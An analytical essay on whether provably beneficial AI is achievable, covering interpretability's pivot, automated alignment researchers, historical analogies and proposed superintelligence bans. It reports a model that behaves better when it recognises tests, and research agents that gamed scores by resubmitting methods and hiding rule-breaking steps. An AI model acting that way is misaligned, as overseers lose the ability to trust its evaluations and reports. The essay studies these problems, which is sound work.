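Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and felt it had learned too little, because it had measured how accurately they reproduced a network's activity instead of whether they were useful. When it tried them on practical tasks, several of its hopes proved wrong. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

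Partial understanding of a model can still be very useful. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found the pattern of internal activity linked to that recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without understanding most of what the model was computing.

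DeepMind's announcement drew a complaint that much of the field had settled for small reductions in risk and no longer aimed to solve the problem. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps.

Some researchers think the field gave up on full understanding too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was mostly a misreading that he and others had helped spread. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a model's neurons. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the signals he examined have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He says that functions that seem unrelated usually developed from one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

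He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one defines "one job". Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing what the whole network will do. But if he is right, the field spent several years trying to solve a problem that mostly did not exist.

### When AI systems do the research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a version of the Superalignment plan on ten known failures of AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Their study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), worked like this:

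1. AI agents surveyed the existing research on one failure.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a way to train the failure out of a small open model.
3. Another program checked the code for cheating. If the code passed, the agent had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on several safety tests, and rejected any method that made the model significantly less capable.
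5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a safety test the agents hadn't been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven of the ten failures that the researchers covered. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't help them.

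The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt each and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so giving the agents many more attempts is realistic.

The monitoring also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid steps that broke the rules. Researchers at Arcadia Impact had similar trouble. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that each of their runs produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output, and that people who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

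All ten failures already had tests that could produce a score. Much alignment research has no such test, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would reach 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 25, so even the best model may have had little skill.

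Other tests suggest that the weakness extends beyond safety research. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged about 51% when choosing which way to take a research project. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with papers that people later published. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, found that the AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

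Good scores on measurable failures could therefore coexist with bad judgement about whether a new model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce a badly misleading safety case even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Suppose that 20 studies all find a model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, they would almost never all be wrong. But if copies of one AI wrote all 20 using the same method, the chance that all 20 are wrong could be close to 10%. Human researchers share mistakes too, but they are less alike than copies of one AI.

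### What ran out

MIRI gave up its 2017 programme partly because it was running out of time. Money wasn't the problem, since MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, more than it had planned, and skipped its usual winter fundraiser partly because donors had already given so much. The idea may also have been wrong, or MIRI may have carried it out badly, and Soares didn't know which. The earlier mathematical work is harder to classify because it produced theorems but never reached the point where anyone could build and test an AGI based on them.

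Superalignment failed for lack of resources, and OpenAI had the resources.

The change in interpretability comes closest to the failure of an idea. Two well-funded teams tried to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, and both found it much harder than they had hoped. But DeepMind's team said it couldn't rule out success with more time and investment, and if Cammarata is right, the mistake was in the theory of superposition, not in the aim. Another reason both teams changed course was that models became capable before researchers understood how they worked.

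Automated researchers could ease the shortage of time, since they can try in two days what might take people months. So far they have done this only where a test could measure their progress.

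## What would a failure to build one show?

Neither the end of MIRI's 2017 programme nor the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team settles whether a provably beneficial general AI is possible. People could fail to build one in four ways, which support very different conclusions:

| Kind of failure | The aim | The method of proof | The assumptions | The researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem shows that the aim is impossible | Nobody can achieve it, as the theorem defines it | It is strong enough to settle the question | Anyone who still hopes to succeed must reject one of the theorem's premises | No reason to blame them |
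| Long effort brings no success | It is less likely to be feasible | It may be too weak or too slow | Little to learn, because nobody got far enough to rely on them | They may have been too few or on the wrong track |
| A system that people believed safe does harm | Little to learn | No reason to doubt it, if the proof was correct | At least one was probably false | They were probably too confident |
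| Someone builds an unsafe system first | It may still have been possible | It was too slow | Nothing to learn | They lost a race, perhaps to people who took less care |

### What survived Hilbert's programme

In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted to put mathematics beyond doubt, and he proposed a project that a theorem later defeated. He planned to write all of mathematics as a formal system, with fixed axioms and rules, and then prove that the system could never produce a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The proof had to be "finitary", which roughly means that it used only simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols, so that even people who distrusted infinity would have to accept it.

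In 1930 Gödel announced that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which defeated this plan. If there were a finitary proof of the system's consistency, the system could presumably reproduce it, because it contains the finitary methods along with much stronger ones.

The word "presumably" is needed because Gödel's theorem doesn't prove that the system contains every finitary method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Gödel and Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays at first left open whether some finitary methods might lie outside the system. Almost everyone came to agree that the accepted methods all fit inside it, but only after about 1934. A proof that beneficial AI is impossible will need a similar premise, that its formal definition covers the systems people want to build. The existing impossibility results don't rule out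 building a system that their theorems don't cover.

Hilbert's central aim failed, but much of the work survived. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used one principle that goes beyond finitary reasoning to prove that arithmetic is consistent, so his result is a kind of conditional guarantee. Other mathematicians worked out how much of mathematics finitary methods can justify. According to Zach (2006), the programme also led to Gentzen's natural deduction, a way of writing out proofs step by step, and to Church and Turing's proof that no algorithm can settle every question of logic. Modern proof assistants descend partly from this work.

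The failure of Hilbert's program did not discredit the people who worked on it. Gödel found his theorems while trying to prove part of mathematics consistent, as Hilbert wanted. Likewise, a proof that provably beneficial AI is impossible might well come from someone trying to build it. A verified firewall would still work after such a proof.

### What long effort shows

Without a theorem, people have to judge from the record of attempts. Suppose there are 100 problems like this one, 50 of them feasible, and people had a 20% chance of solving each feasible one by now. They would have solved about 10, leaving 40 feasible and 50 infeasible problems unsolved. The probability that any particular unsolved problem is feasible would then be 40/90, or 44%. If the chance of solving each feasible problem had been 90%, only 5 feasible ones would remain unsolved, and the probability would be 5/55, or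 9%.

In general, if s is the chance of success by now for a feasible aim, and we start at 50%, failure lowers the probability of feasibility to

(1 − s) / (2 − s).

So failure is strong evidence only if success was to be expected. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly during the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts that astronomers failed to see this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. Their instruments were too crude to detect it until 1838, so s was close to zero and their failure was almost no evidence against the theory.

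For provably beneficial AI, s is hard to estimate. The effort has lasted about 25 years and attracted some very able people, but for most of that time they were few, and they had no general AI to study. Superalignment ran for ten months of a four-year plan. If a workable plan had a 5% chance of succeeding that quickly, its end should lower a probability of 50% to about 49%. A reasonable estimate of s for the whole effort is nearer 20% than 90%. With s at 20%, someone who started with a probability of 60% when the work began should now be down to about 55%.

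The same record gives more reason to doubt that success will come soon than to doubt that it is possible. Suppose a feasible aim has a 1% chance of success each year. After 20 years of failure, the probability that it is feasible is still 45%, but the chance of success in the next ten years is only about 4%. Someone can therefore believe that a provably beneficial AI may well be possible and still not expect one before general AI arrives.

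AI systems that can prove famous conjectures could change this calculation. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years before Alpöge and Claude proved it. If systems that capable worked on the theory of beneficial AI for several years and got nowhere, their failure would be much stronger evidence than anything so far, provided someone had stated the problem clearly enough for them to work on.

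### The comparison with perpetual motion

Ellen suggests that safe long-term AGI could be impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, and asks how testing one safety idea after another differs from medieval inventors trying one wheel design after another. Ellen accepts that the problem might instead be solvable, like flight, which also once looked impossible.

Physicists reject perpetual motion because a machine that put out more energy than it took in would break the conservation of energy, a law that agrees with an enormous number of experiments, and not just because inventors kept failing. Nobody has established a comparable law against beneficial AI. Landry and Ellen think substrate-needs convergence is one, but they haven't shown that its main premise is true. Still, repeated failure can be a good reason to stop trying before anyone has a complete theory. The French Academy of Sciences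 stopped examining perpetual motion designs in 1775, decades before physicists stated the conservation of energy in its general form.

The comparison is most useful as a warning about partial success. A wheel with better bearings turns for longer, but it gets no closer to producing spare energy. AI safety research might similarly be reducing failures in today's models without getting closer to a safe superintelligence. One test is whether a method keeps working as models become more capable. The methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found carried over to larger models, which is encouraging, but those models were still small.

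### Is the research progressing?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged research by how it changes when problems arise. He described a research programme as a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims, surrounded by a "protective belt" of other assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers usually keep the core and change the belt. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a different theory of gravity.

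For Lakatos, a programme is progressive if its changes lead to surprising new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if its new predictions keep failing, or if its changes lead to none and only explain away its failures.

Much of the work on provable benefit is mathematics and predicts no observations, but Lakatos also had a test for work of that kind. He complained that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each problem Carnap solved raised others, so the work appeared productive while it drifted away from the original question. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift, which in extreme cases leaves people solving only problems they created themselves.

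MIRI's mathematical research fits this description uncomfortably well. It started with how to make AI good for people, then moved to how a system could keep its goals while changing itself, how it could trust its own proofs, and how it should reason about unproved mathematics. The problem Yudkowsky rated hardest in 2004, choosing a goal that would be safe to keep, is still unsolved.

Another danger is that people can rescue the aim by repeatedly weakening it. Lakatos studied this with an old conjecture that, for any solid shape, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. This is true of a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but not of a square picture frame with mitred corners (16 − 32 + 16 = 0). Mathematicians could save the conjecture by excluding shapes with holes, and then any other shapes that caused trouble. Taken far enough, this leaves the empty statement that the formula holds for the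 shapes it holds for. Researchers could likewise keep adding assumptions until they had proved only that an AI is beneficial whenever nothing goes wrong.

One can also argue that the research is progressing. Lakatos did not object to changing the problem if the new one was more important, and cryptographers gained a great deal by giving up perfect secrecy. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan also depended on AI learning to write very long proofs, which it has since done. Lakatos might have given them little credit for that, because many people with other plans also expected AI to get better at mathematics. He would probably have given more credit for a world model that predicted a danger nobody had noticed.

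Lakatos also compared programmes with their rivals. The main rival here is experimental work on existing models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that basic methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, had worked better than he expected. By Lakatos's standard, the experimenters are ahead for now. Formal verification is making progress on proofs but much less on the assumptions behind them, and MIRI's work on self-trust looks stalled.

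A programme that rates poorly now may still recover. In 1974 a paper written with Lakatos's help judged that attempts to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment were degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the stronger one. Lakatos said that his test was only for rating programmes, not for deciding what scientists or funders should do. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that this was like a police force that could never arrest anyone. A reasonable compromise for funders is to keep a little money in a programme that is doing badly, in case it recovers.

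### When a system does harm or arrives too soon

Suppose a grid controller with a correct, checked proof blacks out a city. Its engineers had been 90% sure that all their assumptions were true, and the proof allowed a one in 1,000 chance of a blackout if they were. Suppose also that a false assumption leads to a blackout half the time. Out of 1,000 such controllers, 100 would have a false assumption, and 50 of those would cause blackouts. Of the other 900, about one would cause a blackout. A blackout therefore makes it about 98% likely that an assumption was false.

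A failure to build a provably beneficial AI wouldn't identify which assumption was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about scientific experiments. They test a theory only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what. If a design that depends on a battery and the wind fails, the battery might have been weaker than the engineers thought, or the wind might have dropped further than they expected.

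One blackout like this would be no reason to give up proofs, because engineers in the example should expect about 5% of controllers to fail anyway. But if 30 of the first 100 failed, the engineers would clearly be much worse at judging assumptions than they believed. If they had relied on tests alone, the blackout would be evidence against the tests and wouldn't weaken the case for proofs. With a general AI, the worst failures might leave nobody able to investigate.

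If someone builds an unsafe system first, people learn even less about whether a provably beneficial one is possible. Similarly, if a river floods a town halfway through a ten-year project to build a flood barrier, the flood doesn't show that the barrier would have failed. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky expected that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time. He once thought this more likely than true impossibility. Such a failure would be a reason to regret the race, and perhaps to criticise the people who took part in it.

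### Who has to prove what?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wants those who think people can control a superintelligence to make their case first. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, but that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that this one is. He himself argues that such control is impossible.

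Researchers often start on a problem before anyone has proved it can be solved, and trying is often how they find out whether it can. The Wright brothers had no proof that powered flight was possible when they started. Yudkowsky adds that "impossible" can mean that a proof rules something out, or just that "I can't see any way to do that". The claim that nobody can ever build a friendly AI is about every possible design, so one working example would refute it. The claim also covers human minds, and the existence of kind people shows that minds can be good for others, though it doesn't show that those people would stay kind with a superintelligence's powers or that anyone could prove beforehand that they would.

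The burden of proof depends on what someone wants to do. A researcher who wants a grant needs to show only a reasonable chance of learning something useful. A company that wants to switch on a system that might kill everyone should have to show that the system is safe enough, whether or not anyone has proved safety impossible. Yampolskiy's demand is reasonable for the company but too strict for the researcher.

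He also sets a very high standard for success. He studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that partial safety isn't good enough when human extinction is possible. But a one in a billion chance of extinction is far better than one in ten, even though neither is zero. His conclusion is also about control, but a machine could in principle benefit people who didn't control it.

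### Would impossible be better than very hard?

*Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult* argues that a superintelligence that doesn't share human goals might be more limited if alignment is impossible than if it is merely too hard for people. If it is merely too hard for people, the superintelligence may solve it and build thousands of capable assistants that share its own goals, which it couldn't safely do if alignment were impossible. For example, to control people's brains with tiny robots, it would have to delegate the work to agents it could trust, because a single central system probably couldn't handle all the local detail.

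The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argued that if people can't control an AI more powerful than they are, an AI may have the same problem with a more powerful successor. An AI that understood this might hesitate to build one.

This is limited comfort because an AI might be able to copy itself exactly, and its copies might already share its goals. It could also use ordinary software, or pay or threaten people. A commenter pointed out that alignment comes in degrees, and that better methods make it safe to delegate to more powerful systems. The writer replied that the effect on people then depends on whether they would have succeeded.

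For example, suppose that the first AGI has a complexity of 100 on some scale, that people can align systems up to 90, and that the AGI can align systems up to 500. If alignment were harder, so that these limits fell to 80 and 400, the AGI would be weaker and people would be no worse off, because they had already failed. But if people could have aligned systems up to 105, and the extra difficulty lowered their limit to 95, it would turn a success into a catastrophe. So extra difficulty helps only if people were going to fail anyway, and the writer concedes that even a weaker misaligned superintelligence would be bad enough.

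### Finding out early

The right response to failure depends on whether alignment is impossible or just slow. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, an essay from before ChatGPT that its writer no longer endorses, imagines clear evidence that nobody will solve alignment in time. One response it considers is raising research spending from $100 million a year to $2 billion. If progress grows with the square root of spending, 20 times the money makes research about 4.5 times as fast, so 22 years of work would take five. The writer made up these figures. If alignment is impossible, the extra money wouldn't help, and only avoiding the dangerous systems would.

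Christiano has long argued that researchers should find out early whether AI built by scaling up existing methods can be aligned. If it can, they will have a solution for the systems companies are most likely to build. If it can't, a clear account of why would give companies and governments a reason to build something else or wait. He also thinks researchers can test many safety methods before any system is dangerous. For example, if a safety method works only when a model can't tell tests from real use, they can check whether current models can tell, and some already can.

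The most useful experiments are those that would very probably succeed if alignment were feasible, because their failure would be strong evidence that it is not.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a plan for bad news. It sets out three scenarios:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough work can prevent it.
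- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic wrote that in a pessimistic scenario it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. It would treat the failure of its own techniques as a key sign that the problem can't be solved.

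The plan has two weaknesses. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so its techniques might seem to work until it was too late. It also didn't specify in its scenarios how much failure would be enough to trigger an alarm, and a company that sells AI has reasons to wait for more evidence. In September 2026, three of its researchers raised an alarm as individuals, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Jacob Coxon had just resigned to do so, and Evan Hubinger, who had not resigned, publicly agreed with him. They were warning about the danger, not presenting evidence from the company that alignment can't be done.

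Some people want to look for an impossibility proof directly. Ellen thinks funders who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on solutions should spend a few million investigating whether there are any. Someone on an online forum proposed searching for a proof that nobody can guarantee alignment as AI becomes more capable, so that a senator could ask the head of an AI company why it was carrying on. Others replied that the company would say the proof's assumptions didn't apply to its systems. A proof that certainty is impossible also wouldn't stop a developer who was satisfied with being 99.9% sure.

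The search still seems worth a few million dollars. Even a failed attempt would force people to define "control" and "safe" more precisely, which anyone trying to prove safety also has to do. But governments don't need to wait for the answer, because if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, that is already a reason not to build one yet.

### Prohibition or imperfect assurance

Some politicians agree. On September 23, 2026, US lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also pause advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). British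 lawmakers have also sought a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

A ban needs a definition of what it prohibits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the bill has its own specification problem. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence but manage the powerful general systems that people already have. He would enforce this through computer chips, which are scarce and easier to count than software. A regulator could have chips built to do only a licensed amount of computing and then stop until it renewed the licence.

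Other people think imperfect assurance is enough, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2025 that existing techniques can probably align early AGI systems well enough, at least under ideal circumstances, without any deep breakthrough. They also thought theorists were unlikely to understand the risks well enough in the short term to make reliable predictions, which on their view means a proof won't arrive in time.

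The comparison works well for systems whose failures people can survive and correct, but it is much weaker for a superintelligence that nobody could switch off. The Anthropic researchers were writing about early AGI, so someone could accept their argument and still support Aguirre's prohibition.

How long a ban should last depends on what waiting would achieve. Suppose building a superintelligence today has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 20 years of research would cut this to 1%. A temporary ban would then prevent most of the danger, but people would go 20 years without whatever cures and wealth the machine would have brought. If alignment is impossible, the risk would be just as high after 20 years, and people would have to choose between a permanent ban and accepting the danger.
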